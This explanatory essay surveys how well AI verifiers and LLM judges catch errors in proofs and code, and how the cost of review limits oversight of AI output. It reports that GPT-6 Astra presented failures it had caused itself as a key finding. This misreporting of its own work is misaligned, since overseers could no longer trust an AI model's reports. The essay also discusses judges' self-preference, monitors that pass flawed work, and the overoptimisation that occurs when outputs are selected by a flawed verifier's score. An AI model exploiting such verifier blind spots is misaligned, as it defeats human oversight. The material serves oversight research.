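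Process reward models, which developers train to score individual reasoning steps, did especially badly. One of them, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench, an earlier benchmark, and 37.3 on Hard2Verify. The score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on correct and flawed solutions, so a verifier that got half of each right would score 50. ProcessBench has easier problems, solutions from weaker models, and few open-ended questions. Pandit and colleagues also point out that process reward models learn to predict whether a step could lead to the right final answer, rather than whether the step is valid. That prediction is of little use for a proof, where the conclusion is known from the start.

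Verifiers did better with more reasoning. From its lowest reasoning setting to its highest, gpt-oss-120B's score on individual steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6, and the smaller gpt-oss-20B's rose from 59.7 to 70.9. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick checks by the smaller model barely helped, likely because the quick checks all missed the same errors. So the single quick check that makes machine verification affordable may also be one of the less accurate options.

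### Did the models find checking easier than solving?

Pandit and colleagues also had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check their own solutions. On almost every problem, the share of steps that a model judged accurately was higher than the share it had got right when solving the problem. They take this as a hopeful sign that a verifier may not need to be as powerful as the generator.

That would weaken the cost argument, but the test is easy to pass. Suppose a model wrote ten steps and got six right. If it then marks all ten as correct without reading them, it is right about six, so it scores 60% on both solving and checking. A model only has to do slightly better than automatic approval for checking to look easier than solving. The result also concerns accuracy, so it doesn't show that checking took less time or computation.

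The small models in the same study provide better evidence for cheap verifiers. On whole solutions, gpt-oss-20B reached a balanced accuracy of 83.9%, slightly above the 83.2% of o3, one of OpenAI's leading reasoning models earlier in 2025. In 2026, Naik and colleagues also found that small open models were at most about 10% less accurate than frontier models at judging proofs of competition problems, though up to about 25% less consistent when they judged the same proof repeatedly. The researchers then wrote prompts aimed at the small models' typical mistakes, and with these Qwen3.5-35B performed as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small model had the necessary mathematical ability, but a general instruction to judge the proof didn't reliably get the model to use it.

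### What changes a verifier's error rate

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, studied why the same verifier can be good at one job and bad at another. They had 14 open models and GPT-4o each check answers from all 15 models. The problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language, and each had a known final answer that the verifiers didn't see. The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it.

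Verifiers accepted most correct answers to easy problems but rejected more correct answers as the problems got harder, while the false acceptance rate showed no clear trend with difficulty. The case studies suggest that false rejections rise because verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On a hard problem, the verifier's own answer is more likely to be wrong, so it is more likely to reject a correct one.

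The strength of the generator mainly affected the false acceptance rate. Qwen2.5-72B wrongly accepted 32% of the incorrect mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak generator, and 83% of those by Qwen3-32B, a strong one. Zhou and colleagues compared only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, so harder problems don't explain the difference. Weak generators tend to contradict themselves, which is easy to notice, while strong ones make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. Pandit and colleagues saw a milder effect, with all three of their models catching errors most easily when they came from Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three.

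How much a stronger verifier helped depended on the difficulty of the problem and the strength of the generator. On problems of medium difficulty, a verifier's balanced accuracy rose steadily with its own ability to solve problems. On hard mathematics problems, it leveled off at around 65%. Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as a filter for candidate answers. GPT-4o had little advantage on very easy problems, on very hard ones, or when the generator was strong. Neither verifier improved the results much in those cases, so GPT-4o's small advantage there is a weak reason to choose the cheaper model.

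Filtering answers with a verifier narrowed the gap between two generators on one group of fairly easy mathematics problems. Gemma2-27B beat the smaller Gemma2-9B by 10.3 percentage points before GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, and by 2.5 points afterward. A developer could therefore pay for a weaker generator and a good verifier instead of a strong generator.

The finding about strong generators is the most worrying for oversight. If a developer improves the generator but keeps the same verifier, the generator makes fewer mistakes, but the verifier catches a smaller share of them. The verifier has to improve too, and on the hardest problems in this study, a more capable verifier did not solve this. However, most of the models tested were from 2024 and early 2025, and few reasoned at length. When parts of the study were repeated with reasoning models, strong generators' errors were still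 harder to catch, but longer reasoning made the verifiers better.

### Verifiers in 2026

More recent models still pass many invalid proofs. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 model-written proofs for problems ranging from undergraduate exams to doctoral qualifying exams. Experts with PhD-level training judged each proof and explained what was wrong with the invalid ones. They separated fatal errors from slips that a small correction would fix, so a proof with a misprint could still count as valid. The last column below gives the share of undergraduate problems that each model could prove itself.

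| Verifier | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reasons | Undergraduate problems proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21.1% | 26.7% | 55.1% | 64.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 29.4% | 55.8% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 51.0% | 39.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 62.1% | 35.0% | 59.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.8% | 61.3% | 32.0% | 20.5% |

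Even GPT-5.5, which rejected the most invalid proofs of these five models, accepted more than a quarter of them. It rejected 73% but gave a sound reason for only 55%, so many of its rejections were partly luck. Proving ability was a poor guide to checking ability. Claude Opus 4.8 was the second-best prover in the table but had the highest false acceptance rate, slightly above that of gpt-oss-120b, which proved only a third as many problems.

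Extra thinking didn't lower GPT-5.5's false acceptance rate either. At its highest setting, the model proved 64.5% of the undergraduate problems, compared with 53.3% one setting lower, but its false acceptance rate stayed at about 26%. Longer reasoning had helped Pandit and colleagues' verifiers a lot, so there may be a point beyond which more of it stops helping.

These rates are worse than a user would see on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues chose difficult cases. They had a model check each proof several times and kept the proofs on which its verdicts varied. The choice of test can greatly affect the error rate. On Hard2Verify, gpt-oss-120B accepted 20% of the flawed solutions, while on this benchmark it accepted 61%. The two benchmarks differ in subject, grading rules and selection of cases, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed to the gap.

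This makes it hard to replace the experts entirely. GPT-5's 92% agreement with the annotators on Hard2Verify suggests that it can do in a few minutes much of the work that took them 2.5 hours. But the researchers only know that figure because the annotators put in the 510 hours. It may not hold for a different kind of problem or a newer generator, so experts have to measure again how far to trust the machine when either changes.

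Expert labels can also improve the verifier. Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter open model on about 2,000 expert annotations, plus about 1,200 repaired proofs as examples of valid work. Before training, the model accepted 61% of the invalid proofs in their benchmark. The finished system checks every proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes all eight checks. It clearly beat GPT-5.5 on proofs not used in training. If each annotation took as long as those for Hard2Verify, the full set would have taken about 5,000 hours. That is a lot of expert time for one verifier, but the time per proof becomes small if the verifier checks many proofs.

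Requiring all eight checks to pass a proof catches more subtle flaws than a majority vote, but it also rejects more valid proofs. Suppose each check has a 30% chance of noticing a subtle flaw, and the checks are independent. A majority vote, which needs at least five checks to notice the flaw, would reject the proof only 6% of the time. Requiring all eight to pass it would reject it 94% of the time, because one objection is enough. But if each check also wrongly rejects a valid proof 5% of the time, this stricter rule rejects 34% of valid proofs. Real checks come from the same model, so they aren't independent, and both the benefit and the harm are probably smaller than this.

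Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 models as graders, and none agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other. To improve the grading, they had the model argue for each possible grade from 0 to 7, then judge how fair the arguments were, with more effort on the grades still in contention. Compared with an earlier grading system, this improved a standard measure of agreement with experts by 26% and cut the grading error by 14%. Like the eight-check system, it uses more computation to achieve greater accuracy.

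Newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, may well be better verifiers than these. The 2025 scores in particular no longer reflect what models can do.

### Models judging their own work

In the experiments by Singhi and colleagues, the same model wrote the solutions and checked them. This is convenient, but risky if models favor their own work, a tendency called self-preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank answers to medical questions, including their own, and compared each judge's ranking of its own answer with other judges' rankings of it. Every judge was more favorable to its own answer than the other judges were, even those whose answers rarely came first.

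Removing the scoring criteria didn't weaken judges' bias toward their own answers. Hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers doesn't protect against it either, since revealing them reduced the bias by about 8%. If judges were favoring their own names, revealing them should have increased it. Judges also favored answers from a model in the same family about as much as their own, so a second model from the same developer may not be a very independent check.

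More capable models don't seem to be fairer judges. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 models and found that greater capability didn't reduce self-preference and could increase it, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

Some of this apparent favoritism may be ordinary error. A model that has learned something false will repeat it in its own answer and then fail to mark it wrong, but it would also miss the same error in another model's answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controlled for this by using other models of matched ability as a baseline. On MATH500, a set of competition math problems, the measured self-preference almost disappeared on average. It fell from 54.1% to 20.0% for Qwen2.5-72B, and from 30.6% to slightly below zero for Llama-3.2 3B. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of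 general knowledge, 7 of the 11 models still showed a clear self-preference.

In Hard2Verify, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught fewer errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. This may reflect self-preference, or Gemini's errors may have been harder to spot, since GPT-5 also caught the fewest errors in Gemini's solutions. But Gemini also accepted more of its own correct steps (93%) than of GPT-5's (85%), which is harder to explain by how difficult the errors were to spot.

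A flawed solution gets through in either case, but the remedy depends on the cause. If a model favors its own writing, a different model of similar ability should be a better judge. But if models at that level can't detect the error, a different one will miss it too, and only a better verifier or outside evidence will help.

Models also have to judge their own results when they do longer tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested six models on its own everyday work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

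In an earlier round of the same project, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, which *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) described in October. GPT-6 Astra set the models' token limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who checked only the reasoning from the data to the conclusion would have missed the mistake, because it was in how GPT-6 Astra produced the data. The best models in that round met 65% of the grading criteria on average, and a person still had to evaluate the output and fix each mistake.

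## How do cost and error rates limit how much can be supervised?

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Shlegeris (2024) argues that the more central problem for scalable oversight is a model that takes too many actions for people to evaluate them all, even though they could judge any one of them given enough time. People often picture the problem instead as a very capable model whose actions nobody could evaluate, however long they tried.

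Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent writes some code, runs tests and submits the change. A reviewer could read the full record of what the agent did, study the surrounding code and work out whether the change is good or adds a security hole. They only need to know how good this fix is, not what the best possible fix would be. The review might take a day, and the agent may submit dozens of changes in that time.

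The developer therefore has to decide how much human time to spend on each action, which determines how subtle a problem the reviewers can catch. 10,000 expert hours allow an average of 36 seconds per action for a million actions, or 2.5 hours per action for 4,000, which is roughly what the Hard2Verify annotators spent on each solution.

The distinction disappears for extremely subtle actions, because judging even one would cost more than the whole project. But Shlegeris expects much of the risk to come from early powerful models that aren't much smarter than people. It seems implausible that reviewers with the entire project's budget would miss a dangerous action by such a model, and quite plausible that they would miss it with the budget for one action. This is a judgment about future models, and it doesn't cover checks that money can't speed up.

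### Throughput and latency

Throughput is the number of verdicts reviewers can produce on a given budget, and if it is too low, the developer doesn't get enough labels. Latency is how long a verdict takes. When it is too high, agents sit idle while someone reviews a potentially catastrophic action. Shlegeris notes that slow labels also make online training, where the model keeps learning from fresh verdicts, less effective.

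Reviewers can have enough throughput and still be very slow. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result from queueing theory to people who review AI output. If tasks arrive at random, the average wait before a review starts is:

$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \cdot \frac{1 + c^2}{2} \cdot h$$

Here $h$ is the average length of a review, $\rho$ is the share of the reviewers' capacity in use, and $c$ measures how much reviews vary in length. If there is one reviewer, reviews average 2.5 hours and $c = 1$, meaning some reviews are much longer than others, each task waits 2.5 hours on average when the reviewer is busy half the time. The average wait rises to 22.5 hours when the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, and to almost 250 hours at 99%. Once work arrives as fast as the reviewer can handle it, the queue grows without limit. A developer who needs quick verdicts therefore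 has to pay for reviewers who are often idle.

Reviewers may also respond to a long queue by checking less. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, this is rational because every minute spent on one output delays all the others, so reviewers let more outputs through unread and spend less time on those they read. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer in advance. When agents exceed it, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. Each of these options slows the work or costs money, so companies will be tempted to let reviewers rush instead.

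The time available to review each action could also grow. Shlegeris suggests that if larger models learn more from each label, the best way to train them may be to use far fewer labels and spend much more time on each. In the example above, reviewers would spend 2.5 hours on each of 4,000 labels instead of 36 seconds on each of a million. This would make careful expert review practical in training. It wouldn't help much after deployment, because someone would still have to decide whether to accept each piece of the model's work.

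### How many reviews does one valid result take?

Experts can save time by letting a cheaper verifier go first and reading only what it passes. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, give a formula for the work that remains. Let $p$ be the share of candidates that are valid, $a$ the verifier's false acceptance rate and $r$ its false rejection rate. Of all the candidates, a share $p(1-r)$ are valid and pass, and a share $(1-p)a$ are invalid and pass. Experts have to read both groups, so the number of reviews per valid result kept is:

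$$R = \frac{p(1-r) + (1-p)a}{p(1-r)} = 1 + \frac{(1-p)\,a}{p\,(1-r)}$$

The 1 stands for the review of the valid result, and the fraction is the number of invalid candidates that experts read for each valid one.

Suppose a model writes 10,000 proofs, of which 100 (1%) are valid. A verifier with a 5% false rejection rate accepts 95 of the valid proofs. If its false acceptance rate is 61.6%, it also accepts 6,098 of the 9,900 invalid ones. Experts then read 6,193 proofs to find the 95 valid ones, about 65 proofs for each.

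The 61.6% comes from Nie and colleagues' tests on problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. They had gpt-oss-120b judge each solution 16 times and rejected those with enough votes against them. Their system, OSVerify, looks for possible errors and then checks each one separately. It lowered the rate to 29.6%, and to 10.4% after they trained the part that checks the errors. The table assumes that 1% of candidates are valid and that a review takes 2.5 hours, so 1,000 expert hours are enough for 400 reviews.

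| First check | False acceptance rate | Expert reviews per valid result | Valid results from 1,000 expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100 | 4 |
| 16 votes | 61.6% | 65 | 6 |
| OSVerify | 29.6% | 32 | 13 |
| OSVerify, trained | 10.4% | 12 | 34 |
| Perfect filter | 0% | 1 | 400 |

With the same experts, the trained system yields more than five times as many results as voting does. That is still less than a tenth of the ceiling of 400, which no filter can exceed as long as an expert reads every result before anyone accepts it. Running the same judge more often won't close the gap, since the improvement leveled off when Nie and colleagues tried up to 64 votes.

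Passing the verifier multiplies the odds that a candidate is valid by $(1-r)/a$, which is about 9 for the trained system. The valid share of candidates that pass is therefore about 1 in 12 if 1% of all candidates are valid, and about 1 in 2 if 10% are. At 10%, even the voting method would yield nearly 60 results, more than the trained system yields at 1%. Improving the generator may therefore save experts more time than improving the verifier. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers pass a larger share of a strong generator's mistakes, which would offset some of that gain.

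### Which of these numbers are assumptions?

Only the false acceptance rates were measured, and they are probably too low. Nie and colleagues chose the rejection thresholds on the same problems they tested on. Also, the valid Putnam solutions were official ones, while models wrote the invalid ones, so the verifier may have told them apart partly by style. On research-level problems, which included human-labeled valid and invalid solutions, the three methods had false acceptance rates of 64.1%, 42.0% and 37.7%. At those rates, 1,000 hours would yield about 6, 9 and 10 results instead of 6, 13 and 34.

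The researchers capped the false rejection rate at 5% because rejecting a valid solution may lose a discovery. But a stricter filter makes better use of the experts' time. With the trained system on the Putnam problems, 1,000 expert hours yield about 27 results if the filter may reject no valid solutions, 34 if it may reject up to 5%, and 42 if it may reject up to 10%. A developer who can easily generate more candidates should probably accept the higher rate, but it would be a bad choice for a problem where only one valid proof ever turns up.

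The 1% share of valid work is an assumption, and the 2.5 hours from Hard2Verify are probably too low for new research. But the example counts the same 2.5 hours for every candidate, and an expert can stop reading a bad proof at the first fatal error. If bad proofs took half an hour on average, the trained system would yield about 126 results instead of 34. Half an hour may be optimistic for proofs that have already passed a filter, since their errors are likely to be less obvious.

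### Long arguments

A step check usually rejects an argument if it flags any of the steps, so its false alarms accumulate. If it wrongly flags each valid step with probability $f$, independently of the others, a valid argument with $n$ steps passes with probability $(1-f)^n$. For a 1% rate and 100 steps:

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

If errors are independent, a check that wrongly rejects 1% of valid steps would reject almost two thirds of valid 100-step arguments. To keep false rejections of these arguments under 5%, the error rate per valid step has to be near 0.05%, or about one in 2,000. An argument with 1,000 steps would need a rate ten times lower.

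The generator's mistakes accumulate in the same way. If each step it writes has a 99% chance of being right, about 37% of its 100-step arguments are valid, but only about one in 23,000 of its 1,000-step arguments is. So as arguments get longer, $p$ falls, $r$ rises and each review takes more hours. All three changes increase the expert time per valid result.

Real verifiers are less fragile than this calculation suggests. Pandit and colleagues' results for GPT-5 imply that it flagged about 6% of correct steps. It rejected 14% of the valid solutions, whereas independent false alarms would have led it to reject more than 40%, given that solutions averaged nine steps. The false alarms probably clustered in a few solutions, and many may have been in solutions that were flawed anyway.

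A reader without time for every step may check a random sample instead. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculated how much a pass is then worth. If $f$ now stands for the number of false claims among $n$, and the reader checks $b$ of them, the probability of missing every false one is:

$$q = \binom{n-f}{b} \Big/ \binom{n}{b}$$

Suppose half of all documents are flawless and the rest contain two false claims each. A reader who checks five claims in a ten-claim document and finds nothing wrong can be 82% confident that it is flawless. In an 80-claim document, the same five checks justify only 53% confidence. Reaching 80% would take 40 checks, so the number of checks has to grow roughly in proportion to the document's length.

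This assumes the number of false claims stays the same as documents get longer. If instead one claim in five is false at every length, confidence after five checks falls only from 82% to 76%. Spot checks are therefore least informative for long work that is almost entirely correct, which is what a good model produces. Bańka and Chudziak's simulations match the formula, but they don't test it against real checking, because every simulated check gave the right answer.

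### When verifiers make the same mistakes

Requiring an independent second verifier to confirm every flag would prevent most false rejections of long arguments. If both verifiers had a 1% false alarm rate per step, the combined rate would be 0.01%, and 99% of valid 100-step arguments would pass. But if the second verifier repeated half of the first one's false alarms, only 61% would pass.

The same is true of missed errors. Two independent filters that each accept 29.6% of invalid work would together accept 8.8%. If both accept the same invalid work, the second filter adds cost without catching any more errors.

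AI judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider, although the evidence on self-preference had suggested using a judge from a different developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at higher reasoning settings.

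In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. These studies used preferences, scoring criteria and multiple-choice questions, so they don't measure how strongly errors are correlated when models check proofs. Still, their results make it unsafe to multiply error rates as if the checks were independent.

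### When experts make mistakes

So far we have assumed that the experts make no mistakes. Suppose instead that each expert wrongly accepts 5% of invalid work and wrongly rejects 5% of valid work. If their mistakes were independent, two such experts would agree about 90% of the time, which matches the agreement rate that Ospanov and colleagues cite for pass-or-fail grading.

When valid work is rare, even this small error rate would make many accepted results invalid. If 1% of candidates are valid, about 36% of the results that experts accept would be invalid with the trained OSVerify filter, and 77% with the voting filter. A second expert could catch most of these errors with little extra work, because they would only need to read what the first one accepted. With the trained filter, each valid result would then require about 15 reviews instead of 12 or 13, and only 3% of accepted results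 would be invalid. But this again assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent. An error that got past the filter and the first expert is probably hard to see, so the second expert is more likely than usual to miss it.

Nie and colleagues report that OSVerify found a mistake that both people and 12 rounds of AI review had overlooked. The mistake was in an earlier version of a paper proving the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years.

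Experts may also get worse at reviewing when errors become rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so highly accurate output can be more expensive to check properly. A reviewer who has approved 300 good changes in a row is probably not reading the next one very closely. The company can test for this by inserting known bad work into the queue and counting how much of it reviewers catch, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends.

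The total number of errors depends on volume as well as the error rate. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, AI triples the number of applications to a review agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate. Harmful approvals still rise by half, because $3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$. When harm adds up, as with security holes in deployed code, the total still grows if output rises faster than the error rate falls.

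### Checking as an economic limit

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the argument to the whole economy. In their model, companies automate a task when an agent can do it for less than a person's wage. People can afford to verify the result when checking costs less than a budget $B$, the most that anyone would pay for it. The cost of checking task $i$ is:

$$c_H(i) = w(S) \cdot \frac{t(i)}{S}$$

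Here $t(i)$ is how long it takes for the true outcome to become known, $S$ is the checker's experience, and $w(S)$ is the checker's wage. More experienced checkers work faster but earn higher wages, so hiring them can make checking more expensive.

The cost of automation falls as computing power and knowledge accumulate, while the cost of checking depends on scarce human experience. If people can afford to check only 30% of all tasks, the share that agents do and people verify cannot exceed 30%, even if cheaper automation raises the share that agents can do from 20% to 90%. Catalini and colleagues call the 60-point difference between what agents can do and what people can afford to check the measurability gap. They expect companies to deploy agents in this gap anyway, because each company keeps the savings while others bear part of the risk. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends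 on being able to verify* that Catalini compares the result to technical debt that will come due at some point.

The conclusion follows from the assumptions, chiefly that checking stays expensive. The cost formula also treats delay as labor. Catalini and colleagues justify this by noting that whoever approves a decision remains responsible for it until the outcome is known. That makes sense for a venture capital investment, but it fits a written proof poorly, because waiting doesn't reveal whether the proof is valid.

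Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that the effort of reading is also repeated. An author works out the structure of an argument once, but every reviewer or later reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct that structure from the text. If 40 people each spend 2.5 hours on a proof, that takes 100 hours of expert time. Science can keep up only while the effort of checking each paper, multiplied by the number of papers, stays within what researchers can collectively manage.

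Most readers don't recheck a proof. They rely on the journal, the author's reputation or colleagues who have read it. Repeated checking therefore comes mostly from distrust of earlier checks, and one verdict that everybody trusted would make it unnecessary. But Ma also argues that AI weakens the reasons for this trust. Writing a plausible paper used to take expertise and months of work, which kept many bad papers from reaching reviewers.

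### Does checking capacity grow with AI?

The obvious objection to both arguments is that AI can check work as well as produce it. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives a simple way to see what this would take. Let $m$ be the share of checking that machines can do at any volume, $V$ the human capacity for checking, $G$ the number of candidates, and $\kappa$ the human effort each one needs. The share of the work that gets checked is:

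$$\phi = \min\left\{1,\; m + (1-m)\frac{V}{\kappa G}\right\}$$

If machines can do 20% of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, 60% of the work gets checked. Doubling the output without adding people reduces this to 40%. If machines can do all the checking, everything gets checked whatever the volume. These percentages don't measure how accurate the checks are.

Human capacity can grow too. Gan found that submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rose from 1,565 in 2019 to 19,474 in 2026. Reviews grew even faster, from 4,764 to 75,859, and each paper has had about four since 2021. Part of the increase came from a rule, introduced for 2025, requiring every submission to have an author registered to review. The average review shrank from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026, and reviewers' confidence in their verdicts fell from 3.77 to 3.62 on a five-point scale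 between 2019 and 2026. Most of the drop in confidence had happened by 2023, so AI is unlikely to be the main cause.

Human reviewing capacity can grow with the amount of work to review. It did at ICLR because each new paper brought new authors whom the conference could require to review. A model, however, can write 10,000 proofs without adding any experts to check them.

Ma argues that a better generator lets one person produce many more papers, while someone has to apply a better verifier to each paper separately. This is weak as an argument about computation, because a single machine check uses perhaps one or two times as much as writing the solution did, so machine checking can keep pace with machine writing. Ma argues more convincingly that even if the best models become reliable, paper mills and careless authors can keep using worse ones as long as plausible work is rewarded.

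Catalini and colleagues accept that machine checking will become very cheap, but argue that it creates false confidence because the checker shares the generator's blind spots. They represent this by multiplying the rate at which AI drifts from human intentions by a penalty, which they assume is much greater than one. The studies of correlated errors support some penalty, but not any particular size. Machine checkers do still find mistakes that others miss. OSVerify, running on frontier models, found real mathematical mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it, and human experts confirmed them. The preprints' main conclusions held up after revision.

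The review-load formula gives the error rates a verifier must achieve before people can stop reading what it passes. Suppose users want 95% of accepted results to be valid, and the false rejection rate is 5%. If half of the candidates are valid, the false acceptance rate can be as high as 5%. If only 1% are valid, it can be at most about 0.05%, roughly 200 times lower than the rate the trained OSVerify achieved on the Putnam problems. Machine checking alone is therefore realistic for work that a model usually gets right, but far from good enough when almost every attempt fails.

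If experts still have to read every result, AI can increase the number they can review only by making each review shorter. Cutting a review from 2.5 hours to 15 minutes would raise that number from 400 to 4,000. Delegating other work to AI could also free up expert time, but Bartolucci and Vivo show that this depends on how often reviewers miss errors. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and reviewing an AI's version takes one. If 20% of the reviewed versions later need eight hours of repairs, the average is 2.6 hours per task and the team saves time. At 30%, the average is 3.4 hours, which is longer than doing the work without AI.

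The supply of experts could also shrink. Catalini and colleagues argue that people learn to judge work by doing it, so automating junior jobs leaves fewer people who can check AI output later. Gan models the same effect, but it would only appear once the affected generation reached senior positions, and nobody can test it yet.

All of these calculations use a fixed false acceptance rate for the verifier, but that rate will change if the developer uses the verifier's verdicts to train the generator.

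## What happens when a model is trained against an imperfect verifier?

Researchers usually measure a verifier's error rates on ordinary samples of a generator's work. Those rates can mislead when a developer uses the verifier to select outputs, even before any model is trained against it. The highest-scoring of 1,000 solutions is unusual, and it may have scored highest because the verifier is wrong about it.

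### Picking the highest score

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, work through the simplest case, in which a system generates $N$ candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Let $P_i$ be the verifier's score for candidate $i$ and $G_i$ its true quality, both scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the two are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, quality splits into a part that the score predicts and a part that it doesn't:

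$$G_i = \rho P_i + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; Z_i$$

Here $Z_i$ is random, averages zero and is independent of the scores. The system looks only at scores when it picks the winner, $i^*$, so the winner's $Z$ still averages zero. That leaves:

$$\mathbb{E}[G_{i^*}] = \rho \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_i P_i\right]$$

The expected maximum is about 1.54 for 10 candidates, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. With 10 candidates, a perfect verifier therefore raises quality by 1.54 standard deviations, and one with a correlation of 0.5 raises it by 0.77. The weaker verifier would need about 570 candidates to match the perfect verifier's gain from 10.

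In this model, a poor verifier wastes candidates, but generating more of them never makes the result worse. This assumes that score and quality are related in the same way at the very top of the ranking as everywhere else. Suppose one output in 1,000 contains a trick that earns a perfect score but makes the output worthless. A test on 200 ordinary outputs would probably miss it. But the trick has a 63% chance of appearing among 1,000 candidates and a 99% chance among 5,000, and the system picks it whenever it appears.

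Reddy M and Karmakar found that selecting from more candidates with a flawed verifier can eventually lower true quality. They used small programming puzzles and measured each candidate program's true quality as the share of eight test inputs it handled correctly. The flawed verifier was a simple statistical model that mostly counted which instructions appeared in the program. When they selected by true quality, the average rose from 0.08 with one candidate to 0.83 with 2,048. When they selected by the verifier's score, true quality peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048, although the score kept rising. On a larger set of puzzles, true quality leveled off instead of falling. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found the same rise and fall in 2023, when they optimized against a fixed reward model.

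The correlation was also a poor guide to how useful a real verifier would be. With 4,096 candidates on the larger set of puzzles, a verifier with a correlation of about 0.5 reached only 32% of the quality that a perfect verifier did. Language models judging real code had a correlation of only 0.12, yet reached 74% with 32 candidates. Selection depends on whether the verifier is right about the candidates it scores highest, and an average over ordinary outputs is weak evidence of that.

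### Random errors mostly slow learning

In a common kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each problem and an automatic verifier gives each one a score of 1 or 0. Training then makes the answers that scored above their group's average more likely, and the others less likely. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied what happens when the verifier makes random errors. If its false acceptance rate is $a$ and its false rejection rate is $r$, a valid answer scores $1-r$ on average and an invalid one scores $a$. The difference is:

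$$J = 1 - r - a$$

This is balanced accuracy on a different scale, since balanced accuracy equals $(1+J)/2$. If $p$ is the share of the model's answers to a problem that are valid, then in a simplified model of training it changes at the rate:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta \, \frac{J}{\sigma} \, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. If $J$ is positive, the model eventually gives only valid answers. If it is zero, the model doesn't improve, and if it is negative, the model eventually gives only invalid answers. Any verifier better than a coin toss should therefore lead to the same final result as a perfect one, but training will take longer. This would be true even of the verifiers that passed many invalid proofs in Kong and colleagues' benchmark, since $J$ was 0.52 for GPT-5.5 and 0.34 for Claude Opus 4.8.

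The delay is longer when valid answers are rare. With both error rates at 5%, the formula implies learning is about 10% slower than with a perfect verifier if half the answers are valid, but about 2.6 times slower if only 1% are.

Experiments support the theory within limits. Rad and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write Python code, and its accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when $J$ was negative. But in practice, training ends before a model trained with a flawed verifier fully catches up with one trained with a clean verifier. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of flawed verifiers, reports that the model scored 20.8 with a clean verifier. At a $J$ of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

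Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems and deliberately reversed some of the test results. With no results reversed, the model's average score late in training was 0.890. The score stayed within one percentage point of that when they reversed up to 20% of the results, was two points lower at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. Because they did only a few runs at each setting, the true loss at 20% could be almost three points.

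These experiments reversed all the results for a problem's group of answers together, which is a mild kind of noise. A reversed group pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction, but the correctly scored groups outnumber the reversed ones and cancel them out. Reversing individual test results at a 10% rate did more damage, with a best score of 0.854, compared with 0.891 when whole groups were reversed and 0.900 with the clean verifier.

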